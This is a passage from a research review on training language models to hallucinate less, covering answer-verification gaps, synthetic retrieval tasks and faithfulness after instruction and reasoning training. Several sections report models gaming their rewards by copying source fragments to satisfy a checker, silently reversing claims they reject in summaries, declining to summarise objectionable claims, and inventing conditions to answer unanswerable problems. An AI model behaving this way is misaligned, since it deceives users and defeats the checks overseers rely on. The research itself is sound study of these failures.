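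The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they did not reason before answering. The recall test is strict, because a model fails it by missing any one of the four questions. Still, models answered reversed questions less well than direct ones. They did equally well on both when they could choose from a list, so they recognised answers that they did not produce.

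Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put a number on this kind of gap. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score $S$ ranks correct answers $a$ above wrong answers $w$:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, w) \text{ with } S(a) > S(w)}{\text{number of all pairs } (a, w)}$$

Two correct wordings and three wrong answers form six correct-wrong pairs, so ranking five of them correctly gives $K = 0.83$. The researchers first ranked answers by observable scores, such as the probability that the model gives an answer or calls it true, and then by a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal values. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the classifier's $K$ was on average 40 percent higher than that of the observable scores, with differences of 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. On 9 percent of the questions, the classifier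 ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

A checker can use some of this knowledge without further training of the model. When the classifier chose among the sampled answers, accuracy was 12 percent higher, in relative terms, than with the model's usual answer. A further 40 percent gain was impossible because the classifier could not choose correct answers that the model never produced. Training on verdicts would have to get the model to produce such answers to do better than selection, and neither study tests whether it can.

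### Recognition comes first and lasts longer

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked how well models could answer questions and check answers during training. Nobody knows how often a real fact appeared in a model's earlier training data, so they invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They stated each fact in ten plain sentences and fine-tuned eight models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on these sentences. At intervals they asked each model to name the cure, to accept the right cure and to reject a wrong one. The fine-tuning data contained no questions or judgments of answers.

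Every model learned to verify the invented facts before it could state them. For a while, verification was well above chance while generation was close to zero. The gap usually closed with more training, though it never closed in one small model, and the training loss did not show when it opened or closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented facts collapsed. The ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

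They then rewrote the training sentences to give some facts a new answer. The models soon stated the new answer and stopped giving the old one, but when asked to verify, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues point out that nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer had become false. The result also suggests that these models verify by accepting any pairing they have seen before. A model that did this would learn to verify early, forget slowly and keep accepting outdated answers. It could catch invented names but could not reliably tell which of two familiar answers is correct.

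Current commercial models show similar gaps on real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 answered correctly half the time. When checking proposed scores, it accepted the true score in 80 percent of cases and rejected a false one in 88 percent. Given a true and a false score for the same game, it would therefore accept only the true one in about $0.80 \times 0.88$, or 70 percent, of cases, both in 10 percent, and neither in 18 percent. Letting the models reason for longer did not close the gap.

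These experiments show that a model's ability to check answers can differ from its ability to give them, but they do not test joint training, because the models only read statements and practised neither task. They do identify a risk of joint training. If verification takes fewer examples to learn than generation, a mixture with many fact-checks could produce a model that recognises the right answer but still states the wrong one. However, fact-checking examples might solve the problem with outdated answers, because they include claims labelled false, which the rewritten sentences lacked. Davidson and colleagues tried no remedies, so this is a guess.

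### Training a model to agree with itself

Another line of research directly trains models to make their answers agree with their verdicts on those answers. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, started with an example in which ChatGPT answered 15 to "what is 7+8?" and then called "7+8=15" false. They asked models to produce answers and then judge them. GPT-4's verdicts matched its answers only 76 percent of the time.

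Their remedy needs no correct answers. The model answers a set of questions and judges its answers, and the researchers keep only the cases in which the two agree. They then fine-tune the model on both the answer and the verdict from each of these cases, and repeat the process. The loss is the sum of an answer loss and a verdict loss, so this is joint training on the model's own output. For comparison, they trained another copy on all of its output, including the contradictions. The results for Alpaca-30B, in percent, show how differently arithmetic and factual questions responded:

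| Training | Arithmetic, agreement | Arithmetic, correct answers | Factual questions, agreement | Factual questions, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 66.8 | 79.9 | 66.3 |
| All output | 62.6 | 69.1 | 74.8 | 68.4 |
| Consistent output, three rounds | 96.5 | 72.7 | 96.4 | 67.5 |

In both cases, the model's verdicts came to match its answers almost all the time. Correct answers rose by 5.9 points in arithmetic but only 1.2 points on factual questions, less than without filtering. Li and colleagues suggest that filtering improves both answering and checking when the two have different strengths, and otherwise improves only the weaker one, which on factual questions was checking. If a model has stored the wrong year, its answer and verdict can still agree, and training on that agreement will only reinforce the error. The comparison can't show how much the verdicts contributed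 to the arithmetic gain, because both trained copies learned from answers and verdicts.

Forcing a model's answers and verdicts to agree can even ruin the answers. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the score a model gives an answer when producing it with the score it gives when judging it. They then trained the model to rank answers in the same order both ways. One version of the training adjusts the verdicts to fit the answers, and the other does the reverse.

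Answer quality here is the reciprocal rank of the correct answer, which is 1 if it is the model's first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on. With Gemma-2-2B on trivia questions, adjusting the verdicts raised the correlation between the two scores from 0.19 to 0.57, but average reciprocal rank fell from 0.53 to 0.10. This adjustment had little effect on the answers of two Llama models. Adjusting the answers, which is what supporters of joint training care about, also lowered Gemma's average reciprocal rank, from 0.53 to 0.17. On a task that asks for something's category, such as what kind of thing a poodle is, the same method raised average reciprocal rank from 0.19 to 0.43.

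Part of the trouble is that the two scores ought to differ. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct answers to a question, and a good checker should accept both, but a good writer will use the common term far more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, therefore correct the writing score for how common an answer is. One version of the correction compares the probability of an answer $y$ when the prompt asks for a correct answer with its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one:

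$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{asked for a correct answer}) - \log p(y \mid \text{asked for an incorrect answer})$$

Suppose someone asks a model for a noble gas, and it gives "hydrogen" a probability of 0.02 and the rare but correct "oganesson" 0.001, so hydrogen has the higher raw score. When asked for something that is not a noble gas, the model gives hydrogen 0.2 and oganesson 0.0005. The corrected scores are then $\log(0.02/0.2) \approx -2.3$ for hydrogen and $\log(0.001/0.0005) \approx 0.7$ for oganesson, so the correct answer ranks higher.

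Training the model so that these corrected scores rank answers in the same order as its verdicts worked much better. For a Gemma model with 31 billion weights, the chance that a correct program outranks an incorrect one rose from 73 to 94 percent, and its verdicts did not get worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled examples achieved about half of that gain, reaching 84.5 percent. More importantly for hallucination, the researchers ranked fixed lists of answers and did not show that the single answer a model gives to a question improves. None of their three tasks tests recall of facts beyond category membership.

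### Answering questions to become a better checker

The clearest benefit from joint training on factual material is that learning to answer improves checking, rather than the reverse. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could spot false claims in long answers without looking anything up. They had Llama-3-8B write long answers, split these into single claims and used Google searches to label each claim true or false. They then trained an adapter to predict the labels.

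To this they added two things. The first was a written explanation after each label (a rationale), based on the search results. The second was an auxiliary task in which the model answers a question about the claim's main point. If a claim gives a wrong date, for example, the model practises answering with the right one. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of true and false claims that the model labels correctly:

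| Training | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 76.1 |
| Labels on original and reworded claims | 76.8 |
| Labels and rationales | 77.5 |
| Labels and question answering | 77.9 |
| Labels, rationales and question answering | 79.6 |
| The same, with half the data | 78.5 |

Adding reworded claims controls for the amount of training data, since it gives the model about as much as the full method does. The version with reworded claims scored 76.8 and the full method 79.6, and Qin and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary task matters more than the extra data. The fairer comparison is probably with question answering without rationales, which scored 77.9, because the version with reworded claims appears to have had no rationales either. That difference is 1.1 points, or about three claims in a test set of roughly 270. The half-data result is more persuasive, because the full method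 was trained on about as many examples as the labels-only version and still scored 2.4 points higher. It also scored 1 point higher than labels with rationales.

The full method also beat plain fine-tuning by 2.6 to 3.2 points on three other models, one with 70 billion weights, and by 2.7 points on claims from biographies. The gain is therefore probably real, but its source is less clear. The questions about false claims come with correct answers, which the labels do not provide, so the model may have learned more facts about the same subjects rather than a better way to check claims.

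The experiment trained an adapter to label claims, which improved detection but left the original model's writing unchanged. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work could use the detector's verdicts as a reward for more factual writing. The model would then be learning from a checker, as in the maths experiment with the separate verifier. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) may be the closest attempt to build checking into the model that writes the answers. It trains models on worked examples of verifying their own factual answers and reports fewer hallucinations.

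### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test for factual text could start from the invented facts of Davidson and colleagues, who have published their code. Researchers would train a model on plain statements and stop while it still recognised many facts that it could not state. They would then set half of the facts aside and continue training three copies of the model on the other half:

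- one copy on questions with their answers
- one on the same questions and answers, plus claims to judge, half of them false but plausible
- one on the same questions and answers, plus as many reworded questions as the second copy has claims

All three copies would then answer open questions about the facts set aside. Each would have forgotten some of those facts during further training, and none would have seen them again. If the copy that practised checking did better on them than the copy with reworded questions, practice at checking would have made stored facts easier to produce. If it did better only on the facts it had trained on, the claims would have helped only by restating those facts.

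The test should include some questions about facts that no copy has seen. A copy should decline to answer these, and one that had learned to check answers might do so more often. That would reduce hallucination, provided the copy did not also start to decline questions it could have answered. The test would also need more facts, because with 150 questions and accuracy near 50 percent, the margin of error on a difference between two copies is about 11 points. With 2,000 questions, it is about 3 points.

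The same design would work for summaries if the researchers put the invented facts into documents. Because the facts are invented, the model could not get them right from general knowledge, and any detail in the summary that isn't in the document would count as unsupported. The document would supply everything the model needs, so summarising is more like maths than trivia in that it doesn't depend on recall. This is a reason to expect fact-checking practice to help more with summarising than with answering from memory.

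## Does training on a simple retrieval task carry over to real documents?

Training a model directly against hallucination requires recognising hallucinations thousands of times, which is hard in real summaries. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a meeting summary that contains the made-up term "fixed liability response". A simple program would not flag the term for checking, and in 2023 human and model judges were too slow and expensive to consult at every training step. The researchers therefore trained models on an artificial task in which a program can detect any hallucination, and tested whether the models then hallucinated less when working from real documents.

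### Finding names in a list

Their method, SynTra, needs a task on which models often invent things. They chose picking names from a list. A shortened prompt might read:

> Here is a list of names: Omar Reyes, Elena Fox, Priya Nair, Ethan Wood, Elsa Grant. Give the first two whose first name begins with E, in the order in which they appear.

The correct answer is "Elena Fox, Ethan Wood". If a model answers "Elena Wood", a program can detect the invented name by searching the list. The real prompts had 100 names and asked for the first five matches. Before training, the two models that Jones and colleagues tested gave exactly the right answer less than 1 percent of the time, and gave only names from the list less than 17 percent of the time. Models also did badly at reversing the words of a sentence, but those mistakes didn't look like hallucinations, so the researchers dropped that task.

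Training raises the probability of the one correct answer, so it discourages all wrong answers, including "Elena Fox, Elsa Grant", which omits a name but contains no made-up names.

Training on names alone could also change how the model writes everything else. To prevent this, one version of SynTra adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{names}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{keep}}$$

$L_{\text{keep}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model on a set of reference prompts, which ask questions about short passages. The model trains on 100,000 name prompts when $\alpha = 1$, and on 50,000 name prompts and 50,000 reference prompts when $\alpha = 0.5$.

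Jones and colleagues also compared training all 13 billion weights with training only a small addition to the system message, the standing instruction that precedes the user's prompt. The addition takes up the space of ten tokens but consists of 51,200 freely adjustable numbers instead of words.

### Results on real documents

They tested the models on answering search queries from retrieved passages, summarising meetings and writing clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The table gives the average percentage of outputs that contained a hallucination:

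| Training | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 35.9 |
| All weights, names only | 31.3 | 58.2 |
| All weights, names and reference data | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| Learned message, names only | 23.6 | 48.3 |
| Learned message, names and reference data | 18.3 | 33.4 |

No version was trained on the three document tasks, so the original model is the right baseline, and any increase in hallucination over it is negative transfer. Training all weights on the names task made both models much better at that task but worse on real documents. Adding reference data to full training prevented this decline for Vicuna but made no difference for Orca. The learned message with reference data was the best version for both models, although for Vicuna it was barely better than full training with the same data.

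Clinical notes make up a third of the average score but only 207 of the 2,059 test cases. With the learned message and reference data, Orca's hallucination rate on clinical notes fell from 47.0 to 28.6 percent. Its rate fell from 12.2 to 10.5 percent on search queries and from 18.1 to 15.8 percent on meetings, but these smaller drops could be due to chance. Vicuna's rate on meetings rose slightly, from 31.4 to 33.3 percent.

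The absolute rates are only of historical interest. Both models derive from the first Llama model. GPT-4 scored each output from 0 to 10 for how well the source supported it, and any score below 10 counted as a hallucination. With an earlier prompt, GPT-4 had reported rates under 3 percent, which the researchers considered far too low.

A second measure gives a different ranking. A program checked whether each medical term in the clinical notes appeared in the conversation. In Orca's original notes, 37 percent of the terms were missing from the conversation. The share fell to 32 percent with the learned message and reference data, and to 29 percent with full training and reference data. GPT-4's evaluation had shown no improvement from that full training. Neither measure is conclusive. For example, a term missing from the conversation may be a correct rewording.

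The count also shows how badly full training on names alone damaged Vicuna. Before this training, its notes averaged 17.6 terms from the conversation and 9.4 unsupported terms. Afterward, they averaged 0.2 and 1.4. Unsupported terms fell by 85 percent because the model had almost stopped reporting what the patient and doctor said.

### Incidental features of the artificial task

Jones and colleagues suggest that full training teaches the model incidental features of the names task. For example, every correct answer is on a single line, so a model can reduce its loss by making line breaks less likely. This is harmless for lists of names, but a clinical note has four headed sections and needs line breaks. A model that avoids them might write "The items are:" and stop. The researchers expected a learned message to act more like a general instruction and pick up fewer of these incidental features.

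They tested this by counting the outputs that contained a line break, averaged over the three document tasks:

| Training | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 30.7% |
| All weights, names only | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| All weights, names and reference data | 28.5% | 29.9% |
| Learned message, names only | 31.7% | 10.7% |
| Learned message, names and reference data | 33.0% | 20.5% |

Full training on names clearly suppressed line breaks, and reference data restored most of them. But the figures don't show that the loss of line breaks caused the hallucinations. Orca recovered most of its line breaks without hallucinating any less. With reference data, Vicuna hallucinated about equally often under full training and with the learned message, even though its line breaks differed clearly between the two.

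Some other incidental feature may have harmed Orca, but that explanation is hard to test until someone identifies the feature. Poor training settings may also be responsible, since Jones and colleagues chose the settings for the learned message by trying several on Orca, but copied those for full training from Vicuna's developers. Reference data also keeps the model close to its original behaviour in general, not just in its formatting. A better test would vary the form of the correct answers, with some on one line, some on several and some in full sentences. If the format caused the harm, the harm should mostly disappear.

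Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B to look up numbers in long lists of numerical dictionaries. In one version, the prompt included a template for the answer, so the model had little to learn about wording and most of the loss came from the numbers. Models trained with the template did better on questions about real text than those trained without it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned step by step, it improved after training with the template but got worse after training without it. This supports the idea that incidental features of the training data matter, although the tests measured correct answers, not hallucination.

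In the same study, training on numbers helped models find an answer among 20 documents when the other 19 were unrelated to the question. But Mistral did not improve significantly when the other documents were on the same subject, as they usually are in search results.

### Newer artificial tasks

Later experiments mostly confirm that a model can master an artificial task without getting better at real ones. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) fine-tuned models on real questions about long texts and on several artificial versions of them. On one set of questions, Llama 3 scored 0.45 before training, 0.83 after training on real examples and at most 0.49 after training on artificial ones. The version with real names and specially written paragraphs, which looked most like the real task, lowered the score to 0.31. But on a task that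 required citing the right documents, training on the best artificial version worked nearly as well (0.79) as training on real data (0.81).

The researchers traced part of the difference to retrieval heads, components of the model that find relevant words in the source and copy them into the answer. Training on artificial data tended to strengthen many of the same heads as training on real data, but less effectively. The researchers took a model trained on number lookup and replaced the activity of 71 of these shared heads with that of a model trained on real data. Its score on the real questions rose from 0.48 to 0.73. Replacing the activity of 71 random heads raised it only to 0.50.

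The closest successor to SynTra is a method that Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. GPT-4o wrote 10,000 short passages with questions whose answers are a few words long. Some passages contradict well-known facts, so a model has to rely on the text instead of its memory. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B in different ways. The first column below is the percentage of correct short answers on a separate test, and the others are the percentages of longer texts in which an automatic checker found no unsupported statement:

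| Training | Short answers | News summaries | Simplified articles | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 64.2 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.3 | 62.2 | 74.2 | 55.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, short and long answers | 80.9 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 64.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the short answers but made all three kinds of longer text less faithful. The same happened with Qwen-2.5-7B, whose score on news summaries fell from 63.4 to 55.2. Jones and colleagues had found this pattern in older models, with a less varied task.

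Reinforcement learning alone did not solve the problem. When only the short answer earned a reward, the model learned to copy fragments of the source even when asked for a longer text. Copied fragments are nearly always faithful, so the checker's score became meaningless. A separate rating of writing quality fell from 64.3 to 23.5.

Si and colleagues therefore had the model write a long answer as well as a short one. The long answer earns a reward if the model can then answer the question from it without seeing the source. A long answer that includes an invented fact alongside the right one can still earn the full reward. The longer texts nevertheless became more faithful, and their quality rating rose to 79.7.

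Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, also found that reinforcement learning carried over better than ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on artificial maths problems and tested it on real questions that draw on several documents. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the maths problems from 14 to 77 percent but lowered its score on the real questions from 0.59 to 0.58. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the maths problems to 85 percent and its score on the real questions to 0.67. In a smaller model, ordinary fine-tuning did raise the score on the real questions, from 0.36 to 0.40, but reinforcement learning raised it to 0.48.

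The same study shows that incidental features, such as the answer format, can also inflate the benefit of training. In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded models only for putting their answers, correct or not, between the right markers. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the real questions rose from 0.02 to 0.43. Without this control, a reader might think artificial training had taught the model to reason, when it had mostly taught the model where to write the answer. The Qwen3 models gained much less from this format training.

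Retrieval can also be one part of a larger mixture of artificial training tasks. In *LongZero*, Wan and Chen (2026) had a model write all of its own training material, then trained it on that material with reinforcement learning. In a third of the examples, the model must find one item among many similar ones in a long conversation, such as the third poem about tigers, a task much like finding names in a list. The rest are questions that require combining facts from several invented documents. For a model with 4 billion weights, the average score on five tests of reasoning over long texts rose from 54.68 to 57.42, compared with 56.57 after training on questions built from existing texts. These figures don't isolate the effect of the retrieval examples.

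Plain retrieval may be too easy for recent models. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that these models have largely mastered finding a single planted sentence, though they still rely heavily on matching words. Its training task therefore rewords the sentence so that it shares no keywords with the question. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) proposes altering real public documents rather than writing entirely artificial ones, which tend to be simpler and more alike.

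### Training on unfaithful summaries

Another approach uses real documents and adds errors to the summaries. This removes the gap between the training task and the real one, but the inserted errors have incidental features too. When Lakara and colleagues trained their smallest model to prefer a correct summary to a faulty copy, the result depended on the kind of fault. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a faithfulness score of 0.73. Swapping names and other details in the faulty copies gave 0.71. Also rewriting one sentence to add unsupported information gave 0.77, but heavier rewriting brought the score back down to 0.71.

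They suggest that a heavily rewritten copy also differs in style, so the model learns to prefer the correct summary for its style rather than its faithfulness. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why swapping details alone failed to help. The benefit also disappeared in larger models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, where preference training scored no higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

A model can also generate the faulty texts itself, as in *SCOPE* (2025). When Si and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with this method on news summaries, the share of faithful summaries rose from 63.4 to 68.3 percent, but the share of correct short answers on the test above fell from 61.0 to 47.9 percent. Training on either summaries or short answers can therefore harm performance on the other.

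*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* uses errors that models made themselves instead of inserted ones. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarised news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked every passage that the source did not support. This produced about 112,000 training summaries. The baseline was fine-tuning on only the faithful summaries, so the comparison shows the effect of adding the marked errors.

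The researchers tried three ways of using the marks. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and pushes down the probability $p$ of each marked token. Unlikelihood training does this too, but with a different loss:

$$L_{\text{ascent}} = \log p \qquad L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\log(1 - p)$$

When the probability $p$ of an erroneous token falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the unlikelihood loss drops from 0.69 to 0.01, close to its minimum of 0. The ascent loss drops from −0.69 to −4.6 and has no minimum, so training keeps lowering the probability of a token that the model would almost never write anyway. Gradient ascent helped only when the errors had 1 percent of the weight in the loss, and larger weights could leave the model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training gave steady gains with weights up to 70 percent.

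The third method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second's. On chat conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model's consistency scores (out of 5) were 4.58 for the baseline, 4.64 for gradient ascent, 4.75 for unlikelihood training and 4.76 for task vector negation.

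These gains are modest. GPT-4o supplied both the marks and the consistency scores, so the models may partly have learned to produce what it rates highly. A separate automatic measure also improved, which eases this concern, but a third mostly got worse. The researchers distrust the third measure because it depends on token probabilities, which their training deliberately changes. They did not check the marks against human judgement.

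Developers can now run automatic checkers on real text during training, which also weakens the original reason for using artificial tasks. *HARPO* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion weights to detect hallucinations and uses it to supply rewards. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a model answers medical questions from retrieved evidence. Rewarding the model only for correct answers raised the rate of fabricated justifications from 16.5 to 31.8 percent. Adding an automatic faithfulness check to the reward brought the rate down to 4.7 percent with no loss of accuracy. Such a check can still miss misleading emphasis or an omitted warning, and a search through a list of names would miss these too.

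## Does training to follow instructions or to reason weaken grounding?

Most developers want a model that does more than summarise documents, so they also train it to follow open-ended instructions, such as a request for a poem or advice, and often to reason through hard problems. They can drop an auxiliary task that makes summaries less faithful, but they can hardly drop these two kinds of training, so any harm from them matters more.

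### Instructions after grounding, and the reverse

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B first on grounding tasks (short answers copied from retrieved passages, answers in full sentences, and news summaries) and then on about 257,000 general instructions with answers. During the second stage, the model's score for following instructions, a GPT-4 rating scaled from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Its faithfulness on tasks it answered in its own words fell from 0.82 to 0.55, as measured by an entailment classifier. Faithfulness fell much less when the model only had to copy an answer.

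On tasks that the model answered in its own words, ROUGE overlap with the reference texts barely changed (0.34 before and 0.32 after), so a developer who tracked only ROUGE would have missed the loss of grounding. That loss is also surprising, because the grounding prompts told the model not to add new information, and a model that had become better at following instructions should have followed that one too.

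The model's summaries of a text on how to draw a spider's web show what went wrong. After grounding training, the summary gave two of the steps. After instruction training, it called the text "a simple and easy to follow tutorial" and "a great way to practice your drawing skills". The text supports neither remark, and the summary doesn't explain how to draw a web.

A likely cause is too little training on answering from a supplied text. Wu and colleagues had removed instructions that came with a source text, so the second stage trained the model only to answer without one. Ordinary instruction data may be similar. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examines three instruction datasets and finds that few of the instructions depend on a supplied text. Marking those few with a special token in training, and adding the token to every test prompt, improved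 most results on tasks that require reading a text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes related work by Goyal and colleagues, in which training a model on answers it had already learned made it rely more on memory and less on the supplied text.

For the reverse order, Wu and colleagues started with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already trained on chatbot conversations. Training it on the grounding tasks lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9 percent, from 0.79 to 0.49.

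### How much of the loss is a change in length

The answers in the instruction data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 76 for the news summaries, and longer outputs have more room for errors. Wu and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness separately for outputs no longer than the reference answer and outputs more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, though it fell more in the longer group, so length explains only part of the loss.

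Brevity also lowered scores, because GPT-4 was told to consider depth, creativity and level of detail when grading. When asked for a sentence describing a baby duck, Vicuna wrote about "a fluffy, downy creature". After grounding training, it wrote that a baby duck is a young duck without its full adult plumage, which is true and answers the request. On a sample of such requests, the score fell by 36.8 percent overall, but by 22.0 percent among answers whose length had hardly changed. Length may therefore account for about two-fifths of the loss, and a plainer style probably accounts for some of the rest.

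### Mixing the two kinds of data

Both experiments train on one kind of data and then the other, which usually does more harm than mixing them, as Wang, Li and colleagues found with their 15 tasks. Wu and colleagues also trained Vicuna on a mixture with equal numbers of examples from each dataset. The last three rows of the table involve their own method, ReSet:

| Training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, own words | Faithfulness, copied answers | Instruction following |
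|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Grounding tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mixture | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| ReSet examples only | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Mixture, then 8,000 ReSet examples | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixture, then 2,000 ReSet examples | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

(For the 8,000 examples, Wu and colleagues print 0.85 in the first column, but their scores for the three datasets average 0.88.)

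Mixing the two kinds of training recovered 0.26 of the 0.30 points that instruction following had lost after grounding training, and lowered faithfulness by only 0.02. Almost all of that 0.02 comes from a set of how-to articles that were not in the training data. The mixture is the fair test of joint training, and it shows a small conflict, compared with a large one in the two-stage experiments. The mixed model was no better at either goal than the model that specialised in it.

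### ReSet

ReSet tries to close the remaining gap by training the mixed model on the best of its own outputs:

1. The model answers prompts from its training data, seven times each, with different settings for how much its word choice varies.
2. Automatic judges score every output.
3. The researchers keep the highest-scoring output for each prompt, and collect 2,000 of these from each of four datasets.
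4. They train the mixed model on the resulting 8,000 examples for one pass, at a lower learning rate.

The score is

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{task}} + 2\,s_{\text{goal}}$$

where $s_{\text{task}}$ measures performance on the task, such as overlap with a reference summary. For a grounding prompt, $s_{\text{goal}}$ is faithfulness, and for a general instruction it is the judge's rating. Suppose one summary has an overlap of 0.40 and a faithfulness of 0.60, and another has 0.30 and 0.90. They score 1.60 and 2.10, so ReSet keeps the second, although it is less like the reference.

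Wu and colleagues report gains in faithfulness over mixing of up to 18.8 percent on one dataset, and the average gain is about 11 percent. A second version drew more outputs per prompt and kept only 2,000 examples in all. They describe this as three-fold less data, though it is a quarter of 8,000. For this version they report gains of up to 31.3 percent on one dataset, and the average gain is about 15 percent.

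The 31.3 percent gain comes from news summaries, where faithfulness rose from 0.67 to 0.88. But the model trained only on grounding tasks also scored 0.67 on them, so ReSet's gain did not come from undoing harm caused by instruction data. The reference summaries used in training probably limited the scores. ReSet replaced them with outputs that scored higher for faithfulness, which would likely have also helped a model trained only to summarise.

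The same classifier chose the faithful training examples and scored the trained model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have adapted to its judges, so they included datasets outside the training data. Results on these datasets show that the gain extends to new documents, but the same classifier produced the scores, so any habit that raises its score would carry over too. Si and colleagues' experiment showed that copying from the source is one such habit. The measure is even weaker for short answers, because any phrase from the passages gets full marks, even if it is the wrong answer.

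The instruction-following scores were partly checked, because in the second version of ReSet ChatGPT chose the examples and GPT-4 scored the final model, which still reached 0.77. That is only 0.02 above mixing, so there was little gain to doubt. No second judge or human raters checked the faithfulness scores. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), a study of refusals, handled this better by using a small judge model during training and a different, stronger one for the final evaluation. ReSet probably made the summaries more faithful, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

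### Newer models and claims they reject

LLaMA-7B is now several generations old. The closest recent study, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026), asked 22 models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in a pair are identical except for the main claim, which a model would accept in one and reject in the other. For example, one might report that a large study found a vaccine safe, and the other that it found the vaccine harmful. The researchers measured how much more often a model faithfully reported the claims it would accept than the claims it would reject.

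On claims that they accepted, nearly all the models were close to perfect, so there was no general loss of faithfulness like the one in LLaMA-7B. These documents average only 264 words, however, and the judge looked mainly at one claim in each. On claims that the models rejected, faithfulness depended on the stage of training. Developers usually train first on example answers and then on preferences, meaning pairs of answers with one marked as better. The gap between accepted and rejected claims, in percentage points, was:

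| Model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion weights | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 |

On safety topics such as health misinformation and social bias, preference training cut the share of the larger Tülu model's summaries of rejected claims that were faithful from 90.9 to 36.3 percent. The share that reversed the claim without indicating the change rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination because the model alters content instead of inventing it, but Ji and colleagues define a summary that contradicts its source as an intrinsic hallucination. Zahraei and colleagues' measure also counts open refusals as unfaithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the largest gaps (32.3 points), but on safety topics it declined to summarise 46.6 percent of the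 rejected claims and reversed only 1.3 percent.

The formal style of the documents probably made the reversals more common. When seven models summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation, 37 to 46 percent of the summaries were unfaithful, but nearly always because the model had softened the claim rather than reversed it.

Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data marks faithful summaries of objectionable claims as the worse answer. To test this, they repeated the preference training on an 8-billion-parameter model with the faithful summary as the preferred answer, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Much of the harm therefore came from which answers the training rewarded, which a developer can change, rather than from an unavoidable competition between two skills. Instructing the models to be faithful was less reliable, since it made five of 15 models worse.

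A lower rate of following supplied text is a fault in a summariser, but it may be good judgement in an assistant answering a question. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models reject a false statement in the prompt more often than the same models before tuning, but only when the statement is terse and unsupported. The difference nearly vanishes when the statement comes in a coherent passage. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), models generally followed contradictory text at least as readily before instruction tuning as after, although Qwen3-8B did the opposite.

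### Reasoning training and unanswerable problems

Reasoning training usually rewards a model for correct final answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how this training affects a model's responses to problems that have no answer. In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model must find the erased integer from the average of the rest. The original problem says the integers start with 1. Without that detail there is no unique solution, but a model with standard reasoning training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. This is a grounding error, because the model added a condition that is not in the text.

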